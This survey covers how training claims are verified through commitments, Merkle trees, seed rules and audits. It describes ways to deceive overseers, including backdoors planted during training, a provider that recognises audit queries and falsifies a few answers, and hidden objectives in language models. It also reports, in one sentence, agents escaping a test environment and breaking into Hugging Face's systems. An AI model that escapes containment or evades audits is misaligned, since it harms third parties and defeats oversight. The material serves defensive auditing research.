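# Pre-commitment and after-the-fact auditing of machine learning training

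## What can be fixed before training and what is left to check afterwards

Pre-commitment and after-the-fact auditing are two ways of testing a developer's claims about how it trained a machine learning model. Under pre-commitment, the developer records a binding commitment to particular data, code and settings, mostly before training begins, and someone else later compares the run with that record. An after-the-fact audit starts once training is over and relies on the finished model, its data and whatever documents the developer hands over. Both methods address the problem that a neural network's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, do not in general allow reliable conclusions about what happened during training, as Berghoff (2020) notes in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*.

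Companies that outsource training cannot watch the work they pay for. Regulators may want to know whether a model learned from texts that teach a harmful skill, and readers of a research paper may want to know whether the training data included the test questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem. Below, the trainer is the party that trains the model and makes claims about its training (some papers say prover or provider). A verifier checks the record of a training run against what the trainer declared, and an auditor assesses a finished model, its data or its documents.

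### A training run as a chain of states

Training starts from initial weights, which are either random numbers or the weights of an existing model. The trainer cuts the data into batches, puts the batches in an order and feeds them in one at a time. After each batch an update rule shifts the weights slightly, so as to reduce the model's errors on that batch. Many update rules also keep running averages of earlier updates, known as the optimizer state, and these influence the next shift. A full description of the run at any point therefore needs both the weights and the optimizer state. Write S for the two together and B for a batch, and one step of training is

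Sᵢ₊₁ = f(Sᵢ, Bᵢ)

where f stands for the update rule with all its settings: the learning rate, the measure of error, the numerical precision. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use the same formula with weights and optimizer state written separately. Random choices, such as the shuffling of the data, come from a generator whose whole output follows from one starting number, the seed.

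Anyone who has S₀, the batches in order and f can compute the final model by applying the formula repeatedly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the weights at any point of a run as the nearly deterministic result of the settings, the seed and the data sequence. The result is not fully deterministic because different chips round numbers differently. The starting point matters much more than the rounding. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, observe that running the same procedure from different random initial weights produces different, equally valid models, so a verifier who knows only the procedure has no single correct result to compare with.

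In the formula, each state depends on the past only through the state just before it, so a verifier can check a stretch from the middle of the run without computing anything that came earlier. To allow this, the trainer periodically saves a copy of the state, called a checkpoint. The stretch between two committed checkpoints is an interval, and running it again from its first checkpoint to see whether it leads to the second is a replay. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the ordered data, settings and checkpoints together a training transcript.

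Checks on separate intervals support a conclusion about the whole training run only if each interval starts where the previous one ended. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for outsourced fine-tuning, ensures this by storing one sequence of states, so that the end of each interval is the same stored object as the start of the next. The first state has to match the declared initial model, and the last has to match the model the trainer delivers.

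### A $1,000 contract, and three reasons to break it

Suppose a customer pays a trainer $1,000 to fine-tune an existing model on the customer's data. Doing the work honestly costs the trainer $500, leaving a $500 profit. The parties divide the run into 1,000 intervals, with 1,001 checkpoints including the first and last. Each interval costs 50 cents to train on average. A verifier replays 20 intervals, which costs $10 at the trainer's computing prices, or 2% of the trainer's cost for the run.

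The trainer's most obvious motive for cheating is to save compute. It saves 50 cents for every interval it skips, and it can also cheat in subtler ways. Su and colleagues test their protocol against trainers that drop part of a batch, reuse stale updates or compute at lower precision than they declared. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this motive in particular. It aims only to make sure that a trainer cannot profit by saving computation, not to catch every deviation.

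A trainer may instead want to change the model covertly, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. Or it may have used forbidden data and want to report a different dataset. Such a trainer isn't trying to save money and may be willing to spend more than the $500. Its reward comes from outside the contract, and the customer cannot see how large it is. Choi and colleagues include this difference in their definition of the problem. They note that earlier work on proof of learning guards only against adversaries that use less computation than the original run, whereas a proof of training data has to withstand any adversary that uses a feasible amount of computation.

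The last motive is to make a result look better than it is. Liu and Sharma give the example of undeclared training data that includes the test set. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, describe a case that is harder to object to, in which a company trains many plausible models of nearly equal accuracy and keeps the one that gives the answer it wants on, say, one loan applicant. Refitting the chosen model from the disclosed code and data reproduces it, and a replay of all 1,000 intervals would find nothing false, because the selection took place outside the run.

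### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

To hold the trainer to one particular run, the verifier needs a record that the trainer cannot revise. The copies of the model saved during training are too large to publish. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes without its optimizer state, so 1,001 copies would take up about 14 terabytes.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 32 bytes, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one comma gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A trainer can therefore commit to a file by publishing its hash. When the trainer later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

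A cryptographic commitment should be binding, meaning that the trainer cannot later reveal different data that fit the same published value, and hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) assumes a scheme with both properties and suggests that in practice the trainer can simply release hashes of its data and weights. However, a plain hash hides only data that outsiders cannot guess. Someone who suspects that a certain book is in the dataset can hash their own copy and look for a match. The trainer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each record before hashing it.

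A verifier may want to inspect one record in a dataset without receiving the rest. The usual tool for this is a Merkle tree, also called a hash tree. With eight records, for example, the trainer hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The trainer repeats the pairing and hashing until a single value remains, called the Merkle root, and needs to publish only that value.

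```
                        root
                /                  \
           h1234                    [h5678]
         /       \                 /       \
     [h12]        h34           h56         h78
     /   \       /   \         /   \       /   \
   h1     h2   h3    [h4]    h5     h6   h7     h8
```

To show that record 3 belongs to the dataset, the trainer hands over the record and the three bracketed hashes. The verifier hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result matches the published root, record 3 was third in the tree when the trainer published the root. A false record would need a hash collision at some level to pass.

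Three hashes are enough for eight records because each level of the tree doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the proof. Thirty levels hold 1,073,741,824 records, so proving that a record belongs to a dataset of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. The same method works for checkpoints. In the $1,000 contract, ten hashes link any one of the 1,001 checkpoints to a single root.

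A hash identifies only exact content. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) counts this as a key drawback, since two texts with the same meaning and slightly different wording have unrelated hashes. A verifier can check whether a precise file is in the hash tree, but not whether a similar one is. The root also doesn't measure the quality of the data. Berghoff's scheme combines a signed root with recomputation of the training steps, but he stresses that even this proves only which data the trainer used. Checking whether somebody had poisoned those data requires separate tests.

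### Four moments

The value of a commitment depends on what the trainer knew when making it. Four moments in a training run matter for this reason.

Before training, the parties can fix the data, the code and the seed. Su and colleagues fix the most in advance. In their protocol, the customer publishes the initial model, the dataset, the update rule, the seeds, the order of the data, the learning-rate schedule, the numerical precision and the number of steps. The initial model and the dataset go on a blockchain as Merkle roots, and the smaller items go on in full. The trainer then has no decisions to make, and a verifier could work out the batch for step 40,000 before the run begins.

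That suits a contract with a settled recipe. In research, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, a scientist seldom knows the final architecture or settings before doing some training, so requiring full commitment at the outset produces a promise that is either uninformed or too vague to check. Their compromise fixes the dataset and the goal at the start and lets the scientist experiment without recording the runs. Once a candidate looks ready, the scientist posts a "blueprint" for that one run and trains under it. The ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict, but it does not show the experiments that led to the blueprint, and the selection that Chou and colleagues worry about happens during those experiments. Chou and colleagues recommend registering the plan for the search itself. They point to an older proposal by Kroll, "procedural regularity", under which developers commit to their whole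 development procedure before any training or evaluation.

**During training**, the trainer can commit to checkpoints as it produces them. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the scientist publishes one Merkle root per epoch (one pass through the dataset). Liu and Sharma record every update in a signed entry containing fingerprints of the batch and of the state before and after the step. Each entry also incorporates the previous one, so a trainer who later inserted an extra step would have to rebuild every entry after it.

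**After training but before anyone has chosen the checks**, the trainer can still commit to its evidence, and this is when Su and colleagues have it commit to the training path. The trainer stores checkpoints during training and at the end posts one root for all of them and another for the final model. Once the trainer has posted the roots, the protocol chooses which intervals to replay. It uses a random number derived from the roots and a public value that nobody could have known when they were posted, such as the hash of a later block on the blockchain. Berghoff had already insisted in 2020 that the trainer must not know the selection beforehand. Under the contract, a trainer that knew which 20 intervals the verifier would replay would have reason to do $10 of honest work and keep the other $490. Without that knowledge, it has to weigh the savings from skipping each interval against the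 chance that the verifier will replay it.

After the draw, the trainer may not add anything new. It must reveal the checkpoints that the verifier requests, along with the hashes that link them to the root, and any file that doesn't match counts against it. A lost file is treated as seriously as a false one because the verifier cannot tell them apart. Su and colleagues therefore require the trainer to keep its evidence available.

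The last two moments can come before the run ends. Under the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier draws intervals after each epoch's root appears, and the scientist then deletes the checkpoints that the draw did not select. The disk therefore never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the drawn ones.

### Where an audit falls on this line

Pre-commitment in the full sense uses the first of these moments and usually one of the next two. The checking still happens late, in most schemes after training. An after-the-fact audit begins with nothing fixed. The auditor can still ask the trainer to commit to its files before the auditor names the ones to inspect. This takes little effort and is worth doing because it stops the trainer from fitting the files to the questions, but it does not help if the trainer had invented the files beforehand. Choi and colleagues describe the underlying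 requirement as uniqueness, meaning that the trainer must be unable to find a second dataset that would have led to the same weights through a valid run. They secure it by constraining the initial weights and the order of the data, which an agreement reached after the run can no longer do.

An older distinction in the auditing literature divides audits at the model's release rather than at the start of training. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) separates a priori audits, which take place before deployment, from post-hoc audits, which happen later in response to undesirable behaviour or some other trigger. A fairness test on a finished but unreleased model is therefore a priori, even though it takes place after training. A priori audits cover only problems that somebody anticipated, and some audits need the very prediction that a person complains about,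 which does not exist before deployment. Reuel and colleagues mention that lawyers and regulators face a similar choice between *ex ante* rules and *post hoc* adjudication.

Post-hoc audits need earlier commitments because, by the time someone complains, the parties may give the auditor data or a model that differs from what they originally used, whether by mistake or on purpose. Without a commitment, even an auditor everyone trusts cannot detect the substitution. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have the training phase issue a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to its training data, extend the receipt with each prediction, and check the audit's inputs against it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* uses a similar division. The trainer first commits to its data and their order and proves that its training followed from them. A user can then ask a question of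 their choice about the data and weights and get an answer that the trainer cannot falsify.

Auditors can ask questions that nobody had in mind when training began, provided that somebody committed to the training material in time. Many models have no record of such a commitment, so their auditors must either accept the trainer's word that the dataset they are shown is the one the model learned from, or look for evidence in the model's behaviour and weights.

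## Auditing a finished model without prior commitments

Papers on auditing usually describe an auditor's access to a model with terms such as black-box and white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. White-box access, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines it, also lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. A third term, outside-the-box access, covers code, documentation, data and the developer's test results.

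Other authors define white-box access differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include the training data in it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, say that it typically excludes the training data. A contract that promises "white-box access" therefore leaves much unclear about what the auditor will receive unless it also lists the items.

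The people with the most reason to question a model tend to have the least access to it. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator investigating an incident typically has only inputs, outputs and what anyone can observe from outside. A company that deploys someone else's model has its own logs and prompts but no weights. Only the model's owner has full access, and even the owner can miss behaviour, because *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that never appears in controlled testing.

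### Queries

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model, because it is what people will actually use, while the data, the code and the architecture could each have led to many other models. They compare querying to crash-testing a car, which doesn't require a blueprint of the engine.

A query audit works even on models whose developers never prepared for one. The auditor can also invent cases that have not come up yet, such as job applicants with unusual careers, and test the model on them before release. Because the test does not depend on how the model works inside, the auditor can reuse it after the developer changes the architecture.

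An auditor can also look for harms that nobody had in mind when training began. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind its News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. A commitment made in 2017 could have proved that Facebook used the weighting it had declared, but finding out that the weighting was a bad idea required looking at the results.

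Queries reveal little about how a model was made. They don't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers intent when it assigns blame. Chou and colleagues add that an auditor with only query access would not notice that somebody had edited the model's parameters by hand after training. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops holding.

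### Weights

An auditor who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, as often as they like, without the developer seeing the questions. They can also record activations, compare the weights with those of an earlier version, and search for backdoors. Goyal, Cen and Ho, in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), describe an earlier experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective trained into a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and a team limited to the public query interface did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

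Even with the weights, an auditor can learn little about how a model was trained, as Berghoff observed. The files the auditor receives may also differ from the model that customers use. The auditor can test this by sending the same inputs to both and comparing the answers, but this test has all the limits of querying.

### Training data

Auditors ask for the training data because many faults come from it. Cen and Alur mention overrepresented and underrepresented groups, and training data that differ from the data the model will receive in use. An auditor can find these problems by reading the training data and counting, and can also check how the developer collected and cleaned it.

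Training data do not fully determine the model. Suppose that in a bank's records the applicants with high incomes are the same ones who have held their jobs for years. One model may learn to approve high earners and another to approve people with long job histories. Both will fit the records equally well, but they will disagree about a high earner who started work last month. Training may produce either model, depending on the architecture, the learning rate, the initial weights and other choices that do not appear in the records. Researchers call this underspecification or model multiplicity. Cen and Alur conclude that one often cannot characterise a system's behaviour conclusively from its training data alone, and that strict rules about the data's properties are easy to get around for the same reason.

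An auditor who doubts that a model was trained on the dataset provided can look for traces of that dataset in the model. Models tend to fit recently seen examples unusually well, and a data owner can plant marks in a dataset that later show up in the model's answers. Su and colleagues accept such traces as evidence about ownership and data use, but not as evidence that the trainer followed the declared process. A trainer can use the right data and still skip part of that process. Traces of one dataset also don't rule out training on another.

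### Training procedure and documents

The training procedure includes the objective, the settings, the quality checks and the rule for choosing the final model. An auditor who had read Facebook's objective in 2017 would have seen the fivefold weighting and could have asked for a justification. Auditors can also learn from the architecture and the way the components fit together, which Cen and Alur call the model's skeleton. When X, formerly Twitter, published the skeleton of its recommendation system, readers learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow. But one procedure or skeleton can lead to many models, so an auditor can catch obvious flaws and false claims but cannot predict precisely how the finished system behaves. Companies also guard the procedure most closely, and Cen and Alur consider it arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a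 commercial model.

Documents can show what no test of the model can, such as who approved a release and what they knew. Brundage and colleagues list some forty kinds of evidence that a company might provide, including board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use, checkpoint histories and staff interviews. Model cards and system cards, the summaries that developers publish with a release, are weaker evidence. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes them as curated snapshots, often compiled by hand from internal notes.

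The records an audit needs may not exist in usable form. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which prompts, and who approved it. In many current deployments, they write, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and some of it was never written down.

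Auditors who rely on documents also rely on the honesty of whoever wrote them. Chou and colleagues assume that developers will not fabricate documents outright, because the penalties could be severe, but may describe a manipulation so vaguely that it passes for routine work. They think an audit of the code and data would reveal hand-edited parameters because the code would show the edit. That is true only if the developer hands over all the code. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, at the highest of which the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level.

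Even after a serious incident, outside investigators may get little access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

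### Small changes and average scores

A customer who has paid for training but has no record of the run will probably test the delivered model on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Su and colleagues measured how much such a test would reveal. They trained two models honestly, then trained each again on the same 10,000-step schedule while tampering with the run so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer on ten chosen inputs. The tampering changed the answers to all ten inputs in both models.

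The benchmark scores barely changed. ResNet-152, an image classifier, ranked the right label first for 93.14% of images after the honest run and 93.06% after the altered one. That difference of 0.08 points amounts to eight images in a test set of 10,000, while chance variation in which images are in the test set shifts such a score by about a quarter of a point. The share of images with the right label among the top five guesses stayed at 99.79%. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, accuracy on single tokens (words or pieces of words) was 0.024 points higher after the altered run. The share of whole sequences it got right, a stricter measure, fell from 4.5% to 4.0%.

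The experiment was small, with ten inputs in two models, and an auditor who happened to test one of the ten would have seen the wrong answer. But the tampering trainer chooses the inputs, and the auditor doesn't know them. An average over thousands of questions gives each input almost no weight, and a larger benchmark gives it even less. Su and colleagues propose replaying parts of the training, which requires the commitments that are missing here. The difficulty is general. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if a model misbehaves on one in a million test inputs, an auditor who draws inputs at random needs about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

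### A provider that recognises the audit

The audits described so far assume that the auditor is querying the real model. But a company runs the model and passes on its answers, and it can change those answers if it can tell which queries come from an auditor. This conflicts with Cen and Alur's claim that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, unlike audits of human recruiters, who can misreport what they would have decided.

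*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. Meta monitored the names and keywords the regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. Knowing the search terms was enough for Meta to show the regulators a cleaner platform than Japanese users saw, without having to falsify any search results.

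Godinot and colleagues work out how few answers a provider (the company that serves the model, usually its trainer) would have to falsify. They take a model that answers yes or no, for instance to loan applications, and measure the gap between the shares of two groups that get a yes. The model passes if the gap is no larger than some tolerance. One false answer can move the gap by at most 1 divided by the size of the smaller group, so the provider needs at least

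m = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

false answers, rounded up. Take an audit of 400 people, half from each group, and a model whose gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The formula gives 0.01 × 200 = 2. Two false answers out of 400 turn a fail into a pass, and if the smaller group has fewer people, it gets easier still.

The auditor can defend itself with canaries, which are questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it has asked them through the public service as an ordinary customer. If the auditor plants k canaries among n questions, the provider falsifies m answers, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

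1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

If two of 400 answers are false and q is 0.8, an auditor with five canaries catches the provider about 2% of the time, and an auditor with fifty does so about 18% of the time. But the auditor has to obtain a trustworthy answer for each canary.

### Hiding the questions

The protocol Godinot and colleagues propose keeps the provider from learning which answers the auditor looks at. The two sides first agree on a large set of candidate inputs, such as a public dataset of loan applications. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a short digest, which fixes the table as a Merkle root fixes a dataset. The auditor then draws a random sample of the candidates, retrieves only the answers for that sample, and computes the gap.

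The auditor retrieves the answer with a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the table has five answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Multiplying each answer by the number in the same position and adding the results leaves only the third answer. The auditor encrypts the list under a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers and sends it to the provider. The provider does the multiplication and addition without seeing where the 1 is, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. The auditor can also use the digest to check that the result came from the table the provider fixed at the start.

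Because the provider knows the candidates but not the sample, it can no longer repair only the answers that will be checked. To cheat, it has to do so across the whole candidate set before the auditor draws the sample. This is itself a commitment made before the checks are chosen, although it binds the provider to a set of answers and not to a way of training.

Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on models they trained with three real datasets, covering credit-card defaults, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and hate speech online (HateDay). The audit sample was half the candidate set, and the provider wanted to hide half of the true gap. They did not pit a live cheater against an auditor. They measured each model's gap and put it into their formulas, with these results for four of the seven combinations of dataset and group:

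| Dataset and group | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden sample | Caught with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Caught with 50 canaries, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The provider has to falsify about four times as many answers and is up to twice as likely to be caught. The number of false answers doubles once because the candidate set is twice as large as the sample. This doesn't improve detection, because the share of false answers stays the same, and the chance that canaries catch the provider depends only on that share. The number doubles again because the provider has to overcorrect. If it reduced the gap on the candidate set to exactly the tolerance, it would still fail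 on roughly half of all random samples. Overcorrecting raises the share of false answers, which improves detection.

The table may overstate how far the provider has to overcorrect. The theorem behind the figures gives a safety margin that is enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, here 80%, but a smaller margin might also be enough. In all seven combinations the margin is larger than the tolerance, which would require a gap below zero, so the figures are for a provider that eliminates the gap on the candidate set entirely. A provider that accepted a higher risk of failing could falsify fewer answers, which would reduce the auditor's advantage.

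The method struggles on HateDay. The smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates and the original gap was under one percentage point, so a few false answers hide it under either kind of audit. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly. They concede that a provider can still falsify answers across the whole candidate set, and that a pass means little if the candidates don't resemble the people the model deals with. Retrieval is fast enough to be practical. One retrieval took about a millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, and 3.6 seconds from a table of 8 gibibytes.

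### Access, data and computing power

An auditor can also catch false answers by asking for access to more than the answers. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a study of how much this access helps and whether an auditor who is refused it can make up for it with more queries or computing power.

The manipulation test used 1,500 small trained classifiers, each with five input features and a yes-or-no output. An honest developer reports the model's response to the auditor's query, while a dishonest one reports its response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The auditor's detector is a neural network that receives the query and the reported response and predicts whether the model gave that response to that query. About 1,050 of the classifiers were used to train the detector, 240 to test it, and the rest for tuning.

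The researchers then varied the detector's access to the classifier, the number of queries per classifier (1 to 1,400) and the detector's size (500 to 100,000 parameters). With the least access, the detector saw only the final yes or no. Further levels added the raw score behind it, then the activations of the last one, two or three hidden layers. The researchers ran every combination 64 times and measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

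With only the yes or no, the detector stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. That makes sense because a "yes" alone doesn't show which input it belongs to. (A canary avoids this problem by supplying the right answer from outside.) Averaged over the other settings, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05, bringing the average to roughly 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier and hardly at all after that. Increasing the detector's size made little difference beyond the smallest detectors.

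The balance was different when the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap. Larger detectors cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. An auditor measuring bias should therefore consider giving up access to the model's internals in exchange for more queries only if the model's answers can be trusted.

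Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layer averaged an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 average for those trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer. Combining 3,000 transcripts with access to one hidden layer raised the average to 0.98. With all the data and full access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new kinds. For some new kinds, more access made them worse.

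The manipulation figures come from tiny models and from an auditor who could practise on more than a thousand similar models, each with labelled examples of honest and manipulated responses, which few real auditors could do. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound because a better detector might do more with the same access. The dishonest developer in the experiment also used a fairly simple deception, handing over genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing several layers of activations would be harder than flipping an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

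## Fixing the data, the code and the random seed in advance

If a developer commits to its whole training plan in advance, an auditor can look up what should have happened at any step and compare it with what did happen. Without any earlier commitment, the auditor has to infer how the developer trained the model. The plan must be complete, because if it leaves a setting open, the developer can choose the value later, when it knows what effect the choice will have.

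### A complete list

Su and colleagues call the plan that their customer posts in advance a public task. It has eight parts:

T = (M₀, D, Π, Ω, N, s, m, B)

| Part | What the customer publishes | What the trainer could otherwise decide later |
|---|---|---|
| M₀, initial model | Merkle root of the weights | What the model had already learned at the start |
| D, dataset | Merkle root of the records | Which examples to use |
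| Π, training policy | Optimizer, loss function, batch size, preprocessing, stopping rule | How to turn examples into updates, and when to stop |
| Ω, replay metadata | Seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule, numerical precision | Which of many possible training paths to take |
| N, number of steps | A number | How much work the contract requires |
| s, stride | Steps per interval | How far apart the checkpoints are |
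| m, trainable weights | The part of the model that training may change | Whether to alter the rest |
| B, boundary | Largest tolerated difference between a run and its replay | How large a mismatch to excuse as rounding |

Many fine-tuning jobs train a small set of added weights and freeze the others. If the plan names the trainable weights, the verifier can compare the frozen weights in the delivered model with those in the initial model, without replaying the training. The plan should also set the tolerance for differences, because if the parties set it after a mismatch, each would argue for the number that suited it.

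A written policy doesn't fully fix the code, because two software libraries can implement the same optimizer in slightly different ways. The training record that Choi and colleagues describe can therefore include details of the software and hardware. A trainer can also commit to a hash of the program.

Su and colleagues' list is complete partly because everything on it is public, including the dataset and the initial model. The protocol also does not keep data private during a dispute, so a hospital could not use it in this form to fine-tune a model on patient records.

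### Who picks the seed

A trainer that chooses the random seed can select among models of similar quality. If the trainer in the $1,000 contract wants a model that rejects one particular loan applicant, it can train with 50 seeds at $500 each and declare only the one that gives this result. The search costs $25,000, and replaying the training would not reveal it.

A trainer that controls the randomness may also be able to invent a training record after the fact, using a false dataset that appears to lead to the finished weights. Choi and colleagues trace this to the trainer's freedom to choose the initial weights, and to choose the data or their order when it already knows the current weights. Checking that the initial weights look random is not enough, because the statistical tests are too loose.

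The simplest remedy is for the trainer to publish a hash of its seed before the run, so that it cannot change the seed afterwards. But the trainer may have tried all 50 seeds in private the week before, and nobody can tell from the date on the commitment whether it did.

Choi and colleagues tie the seed to the data. The trainer hashes every record d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes, adds a number r, and hashes the result:

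seed = H( H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₐ) ∥ r )

A public algorithm turns the seed into the initial weights and the order of the data. Anyone who has the hashes of the records can repeat the calculation. If the trainer changes one character in one record, the seed changes, and so does the whole order. The trainer therefore can't swap the dataset and keep the run. It also can't design records to suit the weights, because it must fix the records before it knows the weights. The number r lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Because r has 32 bits, each dataset has about 4.3 billion legitimate seeds. The scheme makes it hard to invent a record, but the trainer can still search for a convenient run if it completes a full training run for each attempt.

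Taking the seed from public randomness removes that choice. Zhao and colleagues design a market in which trainers earn rewards for completing training jobs. Someone who submits a job may already own the finished model and want to collect the reward without doing the work. To prevent this, they derive the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict. A model trained earlier with another seed doesn't count as a correct result, so its owner has to train again.

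If all trainers receive the same seed, however, they should all arrive at the same model, and a thief can copy someone's result and claim to have computed it. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by adding the trainer's identity:

seed = Hash(previous block, trainer's identity)

The trainer can now show that the run belongs to it, even before the blockchain confirms the result. This again gives the trainer a little room to search over seeds. A trainer that can register under ten names gets ten seeds, and one that can abandon a job and restart it after the next block gets another seed. The market would need to limit how many identities a trainer can register and record abandoned starts.

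A trainer could combine these methods by posting its dataset root, waiting for the next block, and hashing the root, the block and its identity into one seed. The trainer could then neither swap the data nor prepare the run in advance.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud designed their seed rule as part of a "proof of training data", which they defined in 2023 as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The verifier must accept an honest trainer with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and must reject a trainer that declares a different dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible computation that trainer uses to construct its false record. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be below one half.

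Choi and colleagues did not prove that their protocol meets this definition. They considered the theory of deep learning too immature for such a proof, so they listed the known kinds of false record and tested a defence against each. They also wanted the checks to use little computing power, because a government that verified models by repeating the training would need as much of it as all the developers together. They accepted that such a light check will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few records.

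Choi and colleagues argue informally that when training starts from random weights, honest training on a second dataset is very unlikely to produce the same final weights. Swapping units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers have thousands. A random start is equally likely to lead to any of these equivalent networks. If their weights are far apart, a trainer would have to try an infeasible number of seeds to land near one particular set.

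Choi and colleagues do not settle when the networks lie far enough apart. They note that the argument fails for a linear model, where every starting point leads to nearly the same solution, so a random start gives no protection.

#### Testing what the model has just learned

A correct seed shows that the declared data and the declared order belong together. It does not show that the trainer used them. For this, Choi and colleagues rely on an effect that they believed nobody had documented before. For a while after a training step, a model predicts the examples from that step unusually well. They measure the effect for an example d at a checkpoint W as

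M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss on held-out texts is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, then M is 0.2. The verifier calculates M at the checkpoints before and after the interval in which the trainer claims to have used d. A jump in M between the two checkpoints suggests that the claim is true. The seed also determines which examples to hold out, so the trainer can't pick them.

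To test the declared order, the verifier draws examples declared for a training interval and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. If the model had not trained on those examples during that interval, about half would. With 100 examples, a count of 70 or more would occur by chance about four times in 100,000.

A second calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer left out. By definition, a tenth of the held-out examples have jumps in the lowest tenth of the held-out range. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them also fall in that range, while few examples that the model has just trained on should. If 4% of an interval's examples fall there, the trainer skipped at most about 40% of the interval, because skipping more would have put more than 4% there. The true share may be zero. The verifier uses the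 limit to decide which intervals to replay.

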